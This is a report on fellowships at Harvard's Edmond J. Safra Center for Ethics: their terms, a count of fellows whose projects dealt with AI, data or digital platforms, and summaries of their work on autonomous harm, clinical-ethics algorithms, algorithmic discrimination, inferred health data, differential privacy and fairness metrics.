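# Fellowships at Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics, and the fellows who wrote on technology

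## How the fellowships work and how much technology research they supported

The Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics, a research center at Harvard University, pays scholars and professionals to spend a year working on ethical problems in public life. It also runs programs for doctoral students and undergraduates. It began in 1986 as the Center for Ethics and the Professions and now belongs to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, though its affiliated faculty come from across the university.

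Four people have directed the center. According to the Safra Center for Ethics' *Report on Activities 2017-18*, founding director Dennis Thompson grounded it in ethical inquiry, and Lawrence Lessig then turned it toward urgent public problems through a shared theme. The next director, political theorist Danielle Allen, tried to combine the two approaches. Eric Beerbohm, a professor of government who had been a Faculty Fellow in 2009-10, took over on July 1, 2023. In the center's *2022-2023 Annual Report*, Allen counted 900 fellows since the founding, including 79 that year. Only six of the 79 were resident scholars on the center's main fellowship, or eight counting two visitors from Tel Aviv University.

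### The kinds of fellowship

The main post is the Fellow-in-Residence. Earlier holders were called Faculty Fellows, Senior Scholars or Lab Fellows, according to the Safra Center for Ethics' *For Academics and Professionals*. The center's *Fellowships in Residence* gives the terms for 2026-27. University faculty, postdoctoral scholars and people working in government, industry or nonprofit organizations may apply, from any discipline and any country. Applicants need a PhD, a professional degree or five years of equivalent experience. They cannot have held a yearlong residential fellowship at the center before, except as a student.

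The fellowship runs from September to the end of May. Faculty receive half their academic-year salary, up to $80,000, so a professor who comes for the full year usually needs a sabbatical or another source of funding for the rest. Postdoctoral fellows receive $7,000 a month. The center sets practitioners' funding case by case, also up to $80,000. All fellows can claim up to $3,000 in research expenses. They must spend at least four working days a week in the Boston area during term and work from the center's offices on at least three of those days.

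The center funds residents, who spend most of their time on projects they choose themselves. Their main shared duty is a seminar where fellows take turns presenting unfinished work. In 2023-24, Chad Lee-Stronach, a philosopher of information ethics, presented a condensed version of a book on privacy there, and two commentators responded.

Some residents hold a joint fellowship with another Harvard center. The possible partners for 2026-27 included the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, the Hutchins Center for African & African American Research, and two centers for bioethics and health law. Joint fellows can use both centers' programs and have duties to both.

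Scholars from the sister center at Tel Aviv University apply through a separate exchange program, which is open only to that center's affiliates, including advanced graduate students. The standard postdoctoral stipend is $8,000 a month for nine months, according to the Safra Center for Ethics' *Scholar Exchange Fellowship Program*. Exchange fellows live and work much as the other residents do, and the Harvard center often lists the two groups together, but the exchange fellows are chosen through a much narrower competition.

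Visiting Fellows bring their own funding. According to the Safra Center for Ethics' *Visiting Fellowships*, the center now awards up to two of these unpaid posts a year, usually for three to twelve months. Visiting Fellows may join the seminar but don't have to, and they seldom get an office. The limit of two is almost certainly recent, since the center's *Annual Report 2023-2024* lists six Visiting Fellows for that year.

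Graduate Fellows are mostly Harvard doctoral students who have finished their courses and general examinations. Students and recent graduates of Harvard's professional schools can also apply, as can graduate students from elsewhere whom a Harvard program is already hosting for the year. Fellows spend the year on a dissertation or another major research project in practical ethics and meet every week to discuss one another's chapters. The residency rule is the same as for the senior fellows. According to the Safra Center for Ethics' *Graduate Fellowships*, the stipend in 2025-26 was just under $41,000, plus a small research allocation. Six students held the fellowship that year.

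The undergraduate program began in spring 2013 and takes about twelve Harvard College students a year. They apply as sophomores or juniors, normally after taking two courses in ethics or political theory. New fellows take an ethics seminar in the spring and then a weekly research workshop each fall until they graduate. They must also write a senior thesis that deals in part with what ought to be done. The funding is small. The Safra Center for Ethics' *Undergraduate Fellowships* lists a single book fund of $500 and the chance to apply for a summer research grant.

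Two more fellowships reflect the center's turn toward the study of disagreement. It has appointed Civil Discourse Fellows since 2024-25, and for 2027-28 it has advertised an Ethics and Civics Postdoctoral Fellowship, open to people who finished a doctorate no more than three years before the start. The holder receives $7,000 a month from September through June and may stay for a second year if the center agrees. The center plans to take three new fellows a year and keep up to three from the year before. Applicants must submit a research proposal and a lesson plan or teaching activity, because fellows build teaching tools as well as doing their own research. Applications were due on November 15, 2026, with decisions likely in March 2027, according to the Safra Center for Ethics' *Ethics and Civics Postdoctoral Fellowship*.

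### How themes steer selection

For much of the past decade the center chose a theme, usually for two years at a time, and favored applicants whose work fit it. In 2017-18 the theme changed from "Diversity, Justice, and Democracy" to "Political Economy and Justice". During that year, before the center had adopted a theme on technology, Allen noticed growing interest in ethics and technology among its members. She began planning lectures and workshops on the subject for 2019-20 and invited several professors whose research or teaching dealt with technological and biomedical innovation to join the faculty committee.

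The center's fellowship theme in 2019-20 and 2020-21 was "Ethics of Technological and Biomedical Innovation." The center gave priority to early-career scholars and practitioners whose work closely matched the theme, according to Harvard University's *Fellowship opportunities at Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics*. The theme for 2021-22 and 2022-23 was "A New Social Compact?", which had no particular tie to technology.

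More recent calls have no theme of that kind. The 2024-25 call, posted on PhilJobs as *Fellows-in-Residence*, was open to any serious ethical question. The 2025-26 call, which appeared in Bioethics Today as *Fellows-in-Residence Program* (2024), was also open, and in it the center announced an interdisciplinary research network. By the next round, the center was describing the network's subject as the ethical and political dimensions of productive and unproductive disagreement. The 2026-27 call excluded nobody, but the center said it would give priority to early-career applicants and to work on disagreement.

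The newest call, for 2027-28, may be a little more open. The version in Fundit's *Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics Fellows-in-Residence Program* keeps the invitation to work on any topic and the network, but omits the sentence about priority. Fundit, a French funding directory, may have shortened the text, or the preference may have moved to the new postdoctoral fellowship, whose set theme is disagreement. Either way, scholars of AI can still apply for residence, but they no longer have the advantage their subject gave them in 2020-21.

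### Who counts as a technology fellow

The center has no title for fellows who study technology. This report uses "technology fellow" for a fellow whose project at the center dealt with AI, data or digital platforms. The label depends only on the project, not on the fellow's other writing, and excludes projects on non-digital technology.

Jason D'Cruz, a philosopher at the University at Albany, is a good test of the rule about projects. D'Cruz led Trustworthy AI from a User Perspective, a research project with a grant from an alliance between the State University of New York and IBM. For 2025-26, however, D'Cruz planned to write a book at the center on the relationship between interpersonal trust and moral courage, according to the Safra Center for Ethics' *Announcing the 2025-26 Fellows-in-Residence, Civil Discourse Fellows, and Graduate Fellows*. On the definition that is not a technology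 project. To count it as one would credit the center with research that belongs to Albany and IBM. (D'Cruz also came as a Civil Discourse Fellow, and so falls outside a count of residents in any case.)

Chloe Romanis, a resident in 2022-23, worked on reproductive biotechnology, which would have suited the earlier theme of biomedical and technological innovation. A count based on that theme would include Romanis and probably Stephen Campbell, who spent 2020-21 on a book about the ethics of choosing disability, with embryo selection among its cases. This report's count excludes both because neither project concerned AI, data or platforms.

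Adriana Alfaro Altamirano, a political theorist, came in 2024-25 with a project on the "art of listening" and the challenges of spectatorship in the digital age. The center listed Alfaro Altamirano among that year's residents, and the post was its first Civil Discourse Fellowship. The project is a doubtful case of technology research. Its title mentions the digital age, but it could be mainly about listening and only prompted by online media.

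Some announcements describe a scholar's research in general but name no project for the year, so that description is the only basis for deciding whether the fellowship supported technology research. Lukas Meier's fellowship clearly qualifies, because his work in 2024-25 dealt with machine intelligence, brain-computer interfaces and consciousness.

### The count

The table counts Fellows-in-Residence and leaves out the Tel Aviv exchange fellows wherever the center identifies them. It skips 2019-20 and 2021-22.

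| Year | Residents | Technology fellows | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | 7 | 3 (Eggert, Marks, Petrella) | none |
| 2022-23 | 6 | 0 | none |
| 2023-24 | 6 | 2 (Lee-Stronach, Rain) | Collins |
| 2024-25 | 8 announced | 1 (Meier) | Alfaro Altamirano |
| 2025-26 | 6 announced, 5 on the mid-2026 list | 0 on the mid-2026 list | Véliz |
| 2026-27 | 7 announced, 6 on the mid-2026 list | projects not announced individually | Afrouzi |

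The figures for 2020-21 are the most reliable because the Safra Center for Ethics' *Annual Report 2020-2021* describes each fellow's work. Three of the seven fellows worked on technology. Linda Eggert studied the ethics of AI, and Mason Marks studied AI, health data and the power of large data companies. Iván Petrella, a former Argentine politician, asked what Latin American liberation theology could add to debates about AI, and how democracies should adapt to technological disruption and digital authoritarianism. The other four wrote about campus speech, disability, discrimination and the teaching of history. The fellowship was fully remote that year, so the fellows met by video.

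Judging by the annual report, two of the six fellows in 2023-24 worked on technology. Lee-Stronach studied privacy and algorithmic decisions. Michael Rain, the founder of an organization for people with immigrant backgrounds, studied the private messaging groups that immigrant communities in the United States use, continuing research begun during an earlier fellowship at Stanford. The six include the lawyer Nitika Khaitan, who has no entry of her own in the report, but a colleague's entry names her as a Fellow-in-Residence and she appears in the group photographs.

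It is unclear whether to count Tantum Collins, a former White House official who worked on machine learning and democratic government, as a resident that year. The center listed him among the incoming residents in *Announcing the 2023-24 Fellows-in-Residence and Graduate Fellows*, but noted that his post belonged to its policy research program, the Justice, Health and Democracy Impact Initiative. The annual report's pages on residents do not mention him. If he is counted, three of that year's seven residents worked on technology.

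The Safra Center for Ethics' *2024-25 Fellows Announcement* lists nine names, one of them a Tel Aviv fellow. Of the other eight, two count as technology researchers if Alfaro Altamirano is included with Meier; otherwise only Meier does.

The share of technology fellows was much higher in the theme's second year, 2020-21, than in later years, but the numbers are too small to show that the theme caused the difference. Three of the seven residents that year were technology fellows, compared with three clear cases among 25 in the four later cohorts up to 2025-26. If the six clear technology fellows had been distributed at random among the 32 places, three or more would still have landed in 2020-21 about one time in ten. If Collins, Alfaro Altamirano and Carissa Véliz all count, the later share rises to six of 27, and the probability of such a cluster arising by chance rises to about one in four.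 A single fellow accepting or declining a place can move a year's share by more than ten percentage points.

The center told applicants that it would favor work on technological and biomedical innovation, so the theme very likely affected who applied and who got in. This stated priority is better evidence of the theme's influence than the count of technology fellows. To measure how large the effect was, the center would need to publish its applicant pools, and the comparison would have to include 2019-20. The theme did not determine the whole cohort, since three or four of the seven residents in 2020-21 worked on something else, depending on whether Campbell's book counts as biomedical. Fellows also worked on technology after the theme ended, as 2023-24 shows.

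The number of fellows also gives little indication of how much technology research got done, because Eggert and Marks, both technology fellows, spent part of the year on other subjects. Eggert completed six papers on self-defense, rescue and the ethics of war, wrote a full draft of one paper on AI and made progress on a second. Marks published on drug regulation as well as on data.

Four of the six fellows who clearly worked on technology held joint posts, so the Safra Center can claim only part of the credit for their work. Eggert's post was shared with the Carr Center, Petrella's with Berkman Klein, Rain's with the Hutchins Center and Lee-Stronach's with Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society. Lee-Stronach had computer scientists as colleagues there and ethicists at Safra, and the book on privacy used methods from both fields.

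Fellows other than the residents were also interested in technology. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, was a Visiting Fellow in 2020-21. Cat Wade, a philosophy student who helped develop ethics teaching at the center that year, was writing a dissertation on algorithmic discrimination. In 2023-24 the Graduate Fellow Nicole West Bassoff was studying disputes over "smart city" projects. A count of every kind of fellowship would find more technology research, but it would mix people on a full stipend with visitors who funded themselves.

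### Two fellows who may never have arrived

The center's announcements list the fellows it chose, but those fellows sometimes withdraw. Its 2017-18 report marks one Fellow-in-Residence and one teaching fellow as having done so. This matters for the two most recent cohorts because, in each, it is unclear whether the fellow most plainly associated with technology ever arrived.

The center announced Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *Privacy Is Power*, as one of its residents for 2025-26. By mid-2026, the Safra Center's *Fellows in Residence* listed the other six people from that announcement as current residents, but not Véliz. She may have been left out by accident, but this is less likely because every other name matches. She is also not among the incoming fellows for 2026-27, which makes a one-year postponement less likely. Her profile at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI,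 *Dr Carissa Véliz*, lists her Oxford posts and doesn't mention a year at Harvard, though short profiles often leave out visiting positions.

Véliz most likely did not take up the fellowship, but the evidence would look the same if Véliz had left early. No public statement from Véliz or the center has been found that settles the question. The "one of six" figure for 2025-26 therefore applies only to the fellows announced, and on the mid-2026 list it is none of five.

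Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi also appears not to have taken up his fellowship, though the evidence is not conclusive. The center named him and six others for 2026-27 in *Announcing 2026 Fellows-in-Residence & Civil Discourse Fellows!*, published on April 23, 2026, but its mid-2026 list of incoming fellows includes the other six and not him. Afrouzi is a philosopher and legal scholar who has also invented AI and robotics technologies, according to a profile at Georgetown Law, where the Center for the Constitution lists him. The profile mentions earlier fellowships at UCLA and Yale but does not mention Harvard.

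Even without Afrouzi, the 2026-27 count may not be zero, because one or more of the six remaining residents could be working on AI. The center described the interests of the whole group, including the Civil Discourse Fellows, without matching projects to people. Those interests ranged from environmental justice to emerging technologies in public reasoning and AI tools for better political conversations. One of the six could also be a Tel Aviv exchange fellow, since the announcement does not identify exchange fellows.

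## Fellows on delegated decisions, discrimination, privacy and AI risk

### Machines that decide whom to harm

Linda Eggert used part of the 2020-21 fellowship to ask whether people may let a machine decide who gets hurt. The question arises for driverless cars, which may have to choose between collisions, and for weapons that pick their own targets. The Safra Center for Ethics recorded a first draft on the subject, "Moral Conflicts and Artificial Intelligence", which Eggert presented at its seminar in February 2021. *Autonomised harming* (Eggert 2023), published two years after the fellowship, takes up the same question, so it probably grew out of the draft.

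Much of the debate is about whether the machines would kill more or fewer people. Eggert asks what else matters. Her case against delegation has four steps.

1. When a car or a weapon acts autonomously, an algorithm and not a person settles whether to harm and whom.
2. Current systems cannot recognize a moral reason as a moral reason, weigh it against others, or care about getting the answer right. Eggert calls the missing capacity "moral receptiveness".
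3. Members of a just society owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents who are able to want to do the right thing. We would not appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge.
4. So there is a moral reason not to hand over decisions about harming, even where the machine would do less harm. Other reasons can outweigh it.

Eggert thinks clever programming does not avoid the second step, because complying with a duty involves knowing that one is bound by it. A weapon could follow a rule never to shoot civilians and look, from outside, like a conscientious soldier. But it would resemble the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", who knows no Chinese and produces good Chinese answers from a rulebook.

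A related puzzle is whether a pedestrian killed by a driverless car has had a right violated if no designer or owner was at fault. On a common view, only someone who breaches a duty can violate a right, and cars have no duties. The pedestrian then seems merely unlucky, like a person struck by lightning. Eggert finds this unacceptable but has no settled alternative. Compensation is easier to justify, because a victim can have a claim to it even if nobody is to blame, whereas punishment requires a culpable person.

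One objection is that lives matter more than the driver's inner life, so a pedestrian has no reason to want a morally receptive driver if driverless cars kill fewer people than drunk and tired humans do. Eggert concedes much of this, saying it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just so that someone can put it right afterwards. She replies that the weight of the reason varies with the decision, but leaves open how much it weighs in any given case. Her argument is therefore fairly strong for criminal sentencing, where a defendant can reasonably want a judge who grasps what is at stake. It is much weaker for emergency braking, since human drivers don't reflect morally in half a second either.

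Francis and Karhu argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that people may sometimes program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do, because others can know in advance how the machine will behave and adjust to it, and because the programmer does not know who the victims will be. If they are right, the real moral choice happens during programming, and the programmer is a morally receptive agent. This undercuts Eggert's fourth step when machines are predictable. The argument is weaker when a machine's makers cannot foresee what it will do, and Eggert stresses that algorithms can follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable.

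An ethics built on rights does not automatically rule out autonomous weapons either. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, had already argued on rights-based grounds that such weapons are permissible, and denied that responsibility was the crucial question. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, examines the objection that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, and asks why it would. Eggert has also continued to write on the subject, with chapters in 2024 on autonomous weapons and on "meaningful human control", according to Stanford University's *Linda Eggert*.

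### An algorithm for hospital ethics

Before the Safra fellowship, Lukas Meier helped to build METHAD, a program that advises on moral decisions in medicine but does not make them. It recommends for or against a treatment in a disputed case. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022), which describes the program, appeared in March 2022, more than two years before the fellowship.

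Staff enter twenty values, together with the patient where possible. These cover the patient's present health, how much the treatment might lengthen or improve life, how likely that is, and what harm it might do. Further questions about the patient's wishes cover whether the patient is an adult, is able to decide, and has an advance directive that fits the situation. If a relative decides instead, there is also a question about how well the relative knows what the patient would want.

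The values feed a network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted links, of a type known as a fuzzy cognitive map. Each node stands for something a person can name, such as "autonomy". At every step a node adds up the weighted values coming into it and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

a_i(t+1) = f( Σ_j w_ji · a_j(t) )

Here a_j is the value of node j, w_ji is the weight of its link to node i, and f is an S-shaped curve. The program repeats the step until the values settle. The last node's value is the advice, ranging from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly for), with 0.5 as the dividing line.

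The team used three of the four principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: do good, avoid harm and respect the patient's autonomy. It left out the fourth, justice, because countries disagree about how to share medical resources. A genetic algorithm found the weights by starting from random guesses, keeping those that came closest to the given answers, and recombining and mutating them.

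Those answers came from 69 cases, mostly from textbooks. Where a book gave no solution, the team's ethicists estimated what a hospital ethics committee would decide. The researchers trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits and training ten models for each. It agreed with the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. In the test cases, its score differed from theirs by 0.23 on average.

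In one successful case, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukemia wanted to stop a harsh but very promising chemotherapy, and METHAD, like the ethicists, recommended continuing it. At first it failed on competent adults who refuse life-saving treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood. It scored treating them against their will 0.3 to 0.6 too high, because many of its training cases paired a large medical benefit with a strong recommendation to treat. The team then added variations in which autonomy was decisive. In the final results METHAD did best on refusals, with 92% agreement on unseen cases, probably in part because of these additions. Agreement was only 60% on requests for futile treatment and 27% on mental health, although there were just three mental health cases.

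The 75% measures agreement with one group's judgments on a small set of cases, so I would not read it as a measure of moral accuracy. A program that always gave the more common answer would also score well above zero.

METHAD also does not answer Eggert's objection, since it is exactly the kind of rule-following system she has in mind. Meier and colleagues can reply that it only advises. They intend no unsupervised use in the foreseeable future, and suggest using it to teach students or give families informal guidance.

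Critics doubted even that. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, the commentator Klugman objects that an AI cannot examine the moral and emotional results of its choices and correct itself. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou titled their 2022 commentary "A Technically Sweet Solution to a Non-Problem" (listed on PhilArchive).

### A job advertisement that mostly men see

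Eggert's pedestrian may have been wronged even though no one did wrong. The same can be true of people who face discrimination, which Cat Wade studied as an Ethics Pedagogy Fellow in 2020-21. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, where someone treats people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more. According to the Safra Center, the dissertation Wade was writing that year explained disparate treatment as unjustified appraisal and disparate impact as unjustified differential harm. She argued that the algorithms that choose what people see on social media can subject them to both.

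A feed might show an advertisement for an engineering job mostly to men because the system has learned to rate women as poor prospects for such jobs. On Wade's account this is disparate treatment, because the rating is an appraisal and nothing about the individual women justifies it.

Now suppose the system rates nobody. Other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a campaign on a fixed budget goes to men, who cost less to reach. Women still lose the chance to apply. If saving the employer a little money is not a good enough reason for that loss, this is disparate impact. Much depends on what counts as "unjustified", so people who accept the account could still disagree about almost any real feed.

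In a third, harder version, the system predicts from past clicks that women will click less often on engineering jobs. It is unclear whether this is an appraisal of women or only a forecast that happens to harm them. *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination* addresses this sort of difficulty, claiming among other things that some conventional ways of separating direct from indirect discrimination seem not to apply to algorithms. In an undated interview, Social Impact Review's *Working at the Intersection of Technology and Race*, Wade says that disparate impact, unlike disparate treatment, need not involve intent. An algorithm has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so either the intent belongs to the company or an appraisal can be wrongful without intent. Wade could take the second view and accept that one case can be both kinds of discrimination. That seems the better reply,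 since a woman who never sees the job has the same complaint either way.

The example is realistic, because in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements had discriminated by sex.

Wade traces such results to two causes that reinforce each other. Companies profit from clicks, and people click on what they expect to see, so companies in a prejudiced world profit from prejudice. She proposes editing the training data so that the algorithm models the world we want. She acknowledges that if police forces removed reports from over-policed districts, they might also send too little help to places where crime really is higher, perhaps because of racist housing policy. The potential harm looks much smaller for job advertisements, where a mistake usually means that someone scrolls past a job she doesn't want.

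Wade is also hopeful because people can inspect and adjust an algorithm more easily than a human mind. She makes an exception for opaque algorithms, which probably include most commercial feeds.

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, judge an algorithm by whether it worsens or eases racial stratification across society, and think equal rates between groups are not enough. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that relying on algorithms is procedurally unjust where the background conditions are already unjust. Chad Lee-Stronach came to the center two years later.

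### Health facts that nobody disclosed

Mason Marks is concerned with systems that infer people's illnesses, whereas the feed in Wade's example predicts what they will click. In *Emergent Medical Data*, Marks (2021) uses the title term for health information that AI draws from behavior with no visible link to health, such as shopping, browsing or posting online.

Marks's main example comes from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, who linked some 950,000 Facebook status updates by 999 consenting patients to the patients' medical records. Words such as "god" and "pray" were associated with diabetes, and hostile language with substance use disorders, links that doctors would not have thought to look for.

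A company could run a model of this kind on people who never joined a study. If a woman asked her friends to pray for her father, the model might raise its estimate of the chance that she has diabetes, and the company could sell the result to an advertiser or an insurer. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, would protect a diabetes diagnosis in her doctor's files. But it mostly binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it often does not cover the same conclusion when a technology company infers it.

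Marks argues that inferred health information can reveal as much as a medical record and should be protected regardless of its source. Facebook has used such inferences to predict suicide attempts and has sent police to users' homes. People could also lose insurance, housing or work because of them. Anyone may make these inferences without a license and with little or no scientific testing.

Marks says there is little evidence that such profiling works, which raises the question of whether a wrong guess can invade someone's privacy. The harm depends on whether anyone acts on the guess, since a false diabetes label can raise a person's insurance premium as easily as a true one.

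Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, points out that AI makes it hard even to identify what counts as health data. If a prayer can reveal diabetes, a law that protects all health data protects nearly all data. This is a reason not to simply widen HIPAA, but a much weaker objection to another of Marks's options, restricting what companies may do with an inference once they have it. Marks also considers limits on collecting the raw data, but grants that a ban would make some websites and apps less functional and prevent useful public health surveillance.

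Marks did most of this work before the fellowship. Marks described the idea in a short 2017 essay, also called *Emergent Medical Data*, and dated a draft of the long article March 14, 2020. The journal published the article in April 2021, during the fellowship year. It lists Marks's post as joint with Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which works on health law, so five of the six clear technology fellows held joint posts, not four.

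The law has changed a little since then. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that companies derive from other data, and lists "emergent" data among its examples. But there is also a new gap in protection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, patients now move their own medical records into AI tools, and the records lose their HIPAA protection when they do.

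### Differential privacy

Jayshree Sarathy, a computer scientist and Graduate Fellow in 2022-23, studied a mathematical form of privacy protection. Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be a randomized method for computing a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

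Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%.

To publish a count of diabetics, for instance, a hospital can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which hardly affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 30 unreliable. Each additional count also weakens the privacy guarantee. Twenty such counts have a combined ε of up to 2, which raises the guaranteed limit from a factor of 1.1 to 7.4.

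Data scientists normally look at their data repeatedly, which differential privacy makes difficult. Sarathy published a paper on this conflict at a 2023 computing conference, the Safra Center for Ethics reported. She and her co-authors interviewed 19 data practitioners, none of them experts in differential privacy, while they used a prototype tool to release statistics about sensitive data. The practitioners thought differential privacy could open up otherwise inaccessible data, but it caused them trouble at every stage of their work, starting with the early exploration in which analysts usually plot the data and look for errors. With 19 people and one prototype, the study can show what sorts of problems arise, but not how common they are. The paper came out during the fellowship, but given conference schedules, she probably did most of the research earlier.

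Differential privacy holds up however much an attacker already knows. Some may object that it sacrifices too much accuracy, especially for small groups. Its defenders can answer that the older alternative, removing names and other identifiers, is failing, and Price notes that AI can help people get around it.

It does not solve Marks's problem, however. Had the Pennsylvania researchers used it, they would have protected the 999 patients whose records trained the model, but the woman who asked for prayers was not one of them. A differentially private model could still infer her diabetes using a pattern it had learned about people in general.

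### Misaligned AI as a public health risk

Leah Pierson, a Graduate Fellow in the same year as Sarathy, wrote a manuscript during her fellowship on the public health risks of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The Safra Center for Ethics recorded that the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, had provisionally accepted the manuscript, but did not record its publication. Pierson also worked on a survey of 824 American bioethicists during the fellowship.

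The general case for a public health approach to AI risk is that misaligned systems could injure many people at once, individual patients cannot protect themselves, and prevention is better than treatment. Health agencies already handle such dangers by testing products before sale and collecting reports of harm afterwards.

Skeptics would say that health agencies have no special skill in controlling software, which is fair. Their other objection, that the agencies already have plenty of proven causes of death to deal with, is weaker than it seems, because public health has always spent money on threats that may never arrive, such as pandemics. The field still debates how much to spend on uncertain benefits. Pierson's other paper from that year, in *The Lancet Global Health*, is about whether global health organizations should give priority to more uncertain interventions.

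In December 2025 the US health department asked for advice on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, responded in February 2026 by calling for rules to protect people from harmful uses of AI. Harmful use is a broader concern than misalignment, but a misaligned system would do more damage in a hospital that depended on it.

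## Fellows on democratic control of code, algorithms and online speech

### Code as regulation

Lawrence Lessig, a fellow at the center in 1996-97 and later its director, is best known for claiming in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people much as law does. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Reading Code in 2005* (2005), a naive libertarianism at the time dominated thinking about the internet, which governments supposedly could do little to control. Lessig answered that control depends on how people build the network, and that they can rebuild it.

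He argues that four things regulate conduct: law, social norms, prices and architecture (the physical or technical setting in which people act). Online, the architecture is code. American copyright law, for instance, generally lets a reviewer quote a paragraph from a novel. But if the publisher sells the novel as an e-book with copying switched off, the reviewer cannot paste the paragraph, even though no legislature voted for that restriction, and no judge can make an exception to it.

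The reviewer can still retype the paragraph, which suggests an objection to the slogan "code is law". Law claims authority over people, whereas nobody has a duty to obey a grayed-out button, and anyone who dislikes a program can often find another. This is a good objection to the slogan taken literally. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that code regulates, because most people will neither retype the paragraph nor switch programs. The contrast with law also makes the lack of public control look worse, since a legislature at least has to answer to voters for the rules it makes.

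In an essay quoted in *Lessig on continuing the work of Code* (2009), Lessig wrote that people in 1999 had paid plenty of attention to changes in law but too little to changes in code. Companies had good reasons to rewrite code in ways that increased their control, and governments gained control as a by-product.

It is uncertain how much of this Lessig wrote at the center. The book's preface opens with a conference in spring 1996 where the novelist Vernor Vinge imagined "ubiquitous law enforcement" through networked chips. Lessig's fellowship followed that conference, so he probably developed some of the argument at the center, but he joined Harvard's law faculty in 1997 and had two more years before publication.

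As director, Lessig worked on a different problem, institutional corruption, which roughly means influences that may be legal but divert an institution from its purpose. The center launched a five-year research lab on the subject in 2009. In *Request for Proposals for the Lab* (2010), Lessig planned to gather data first and develop practical remedies later. Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, was a fellow of the lab in 2010-11. His project was a study of the political system, meant to lead to a monograph on the mechanisms of political corruption. The lab's report on its five years, *Project on Institutional Corruption*, includes a page with only his first name on it. Although Swartz is famous for his work on the internet, this report does not count him as a technology fellow because his project at the lab was not about technology.

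### Why prediction involves political choices

Josh Simons asks Lessig's question about software that learns its rules from data. *Algorithms for the People* (Simons, 2021), his Harvard dissertation, sets out what he calls a political theory of machine learning, and Princeton University Press published the book of the same name in 2023. In his last year as a doctoral student he was already a former fellow of the center, where he had helped lead a project on political economy, according to CRASSH, a research center at Cambridge. By April 2022 he was a postdoctoral fellow in technology and democracy, jointly with the Carr Center. The Safra Center supported Simons during these years, but the book also came out of Harvard's doctoral program. He was later a Labour member of the British Parliament, from July 2024 to May 2026, and a junior minister, from September 2025 to February 28, 2026, according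 to Full Fact's *Facebook posts wrong to claim former Makerfield MP is new head* (2026) and the government biography *Josh Simons MP*.

One of the book's main cases is a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses when someone reports that a child may be in danger. The tool turns the family's records into a score. The county office must look into reports that score above a certain threshold, and by default it drops those that score below another. Staff can overrule the tool, but the office records and reviews those decisions.

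Someone had to choose what the tool would predict, which records it would learn from and where to set the thresholds. If the county lowers the upper threshold, it will reach more children in danger but also investigate more families who have done nothing wrong. The county cannot determine from data alone how many needless investigations are worth one child found in time. Simons calls such choices political because they favor some people's interests over others', and he thinks technical language tends to hide them.

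A reviewer in Boston Review (2024) accepts most of this but thinks that Simons compares the tool with an idealized caseworker, who has empathy, knows the family's circumstances and has studied the history of racism in American welfare. Real caseworkers have bad days and biases, and some treat poor families harshly. The reviewer thinks the choices were just as political before the software, and that machine learning has only made them easier to see.

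Simons can reply that scale matters, since one bad rule affects every family in the county, while careless caseworkers each make different mistakes. But a uniform mistake is easier to find and correct. The reviewer seems right that a county has to compare the tool with the staff it actually employs. This strengthens Simons's larger point, because keeping the old system is also a political choice.

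### Why statistics cannot settle what is fair

Equal treatment has several statistical meanings, and they conflict. This makes it hard to avoid politics by requiring an algorithm to treat groups equally and letting statisticians check.

Suppose a court uses a tool that scores defendants as high or low risk. Half of the defendants in group A would reoffend if released, compared with 30% in group B.

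| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Scored high | 600 | 200 |
| Scored high and would reoffend | 420 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Scored low | 400 | 800 |
| Scored low and would reoffend | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Scored high but would not reoffend | 180 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 180/500 = 36% | 60/700 = 8.6% |

The tool is calibrated. A high score means a 70% risk and a low score means a 20% risk, whichever group the defendant belongs to. But a harmless defendant in group A is about four times as likely to get a high score as one in group B.

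Better programming would not remove the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share who would reoffend, and let H and L be the risks that go with a high and a low score. If those risks are the same in both groups, the base rate fixes the share of people scored high:

h = (p − L) / (H − L)

The false positive rate is then

h(1 − H) / (1 − p)

As p rises, h rises and 1 − p falls, so the false positive rate goes up. Two groups with different base rates can have the same false positive rate only if H = 1, which means that nobody with a high score is harmless. Several research teams published more general versions of this result in 2016 and 2017, after a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts.

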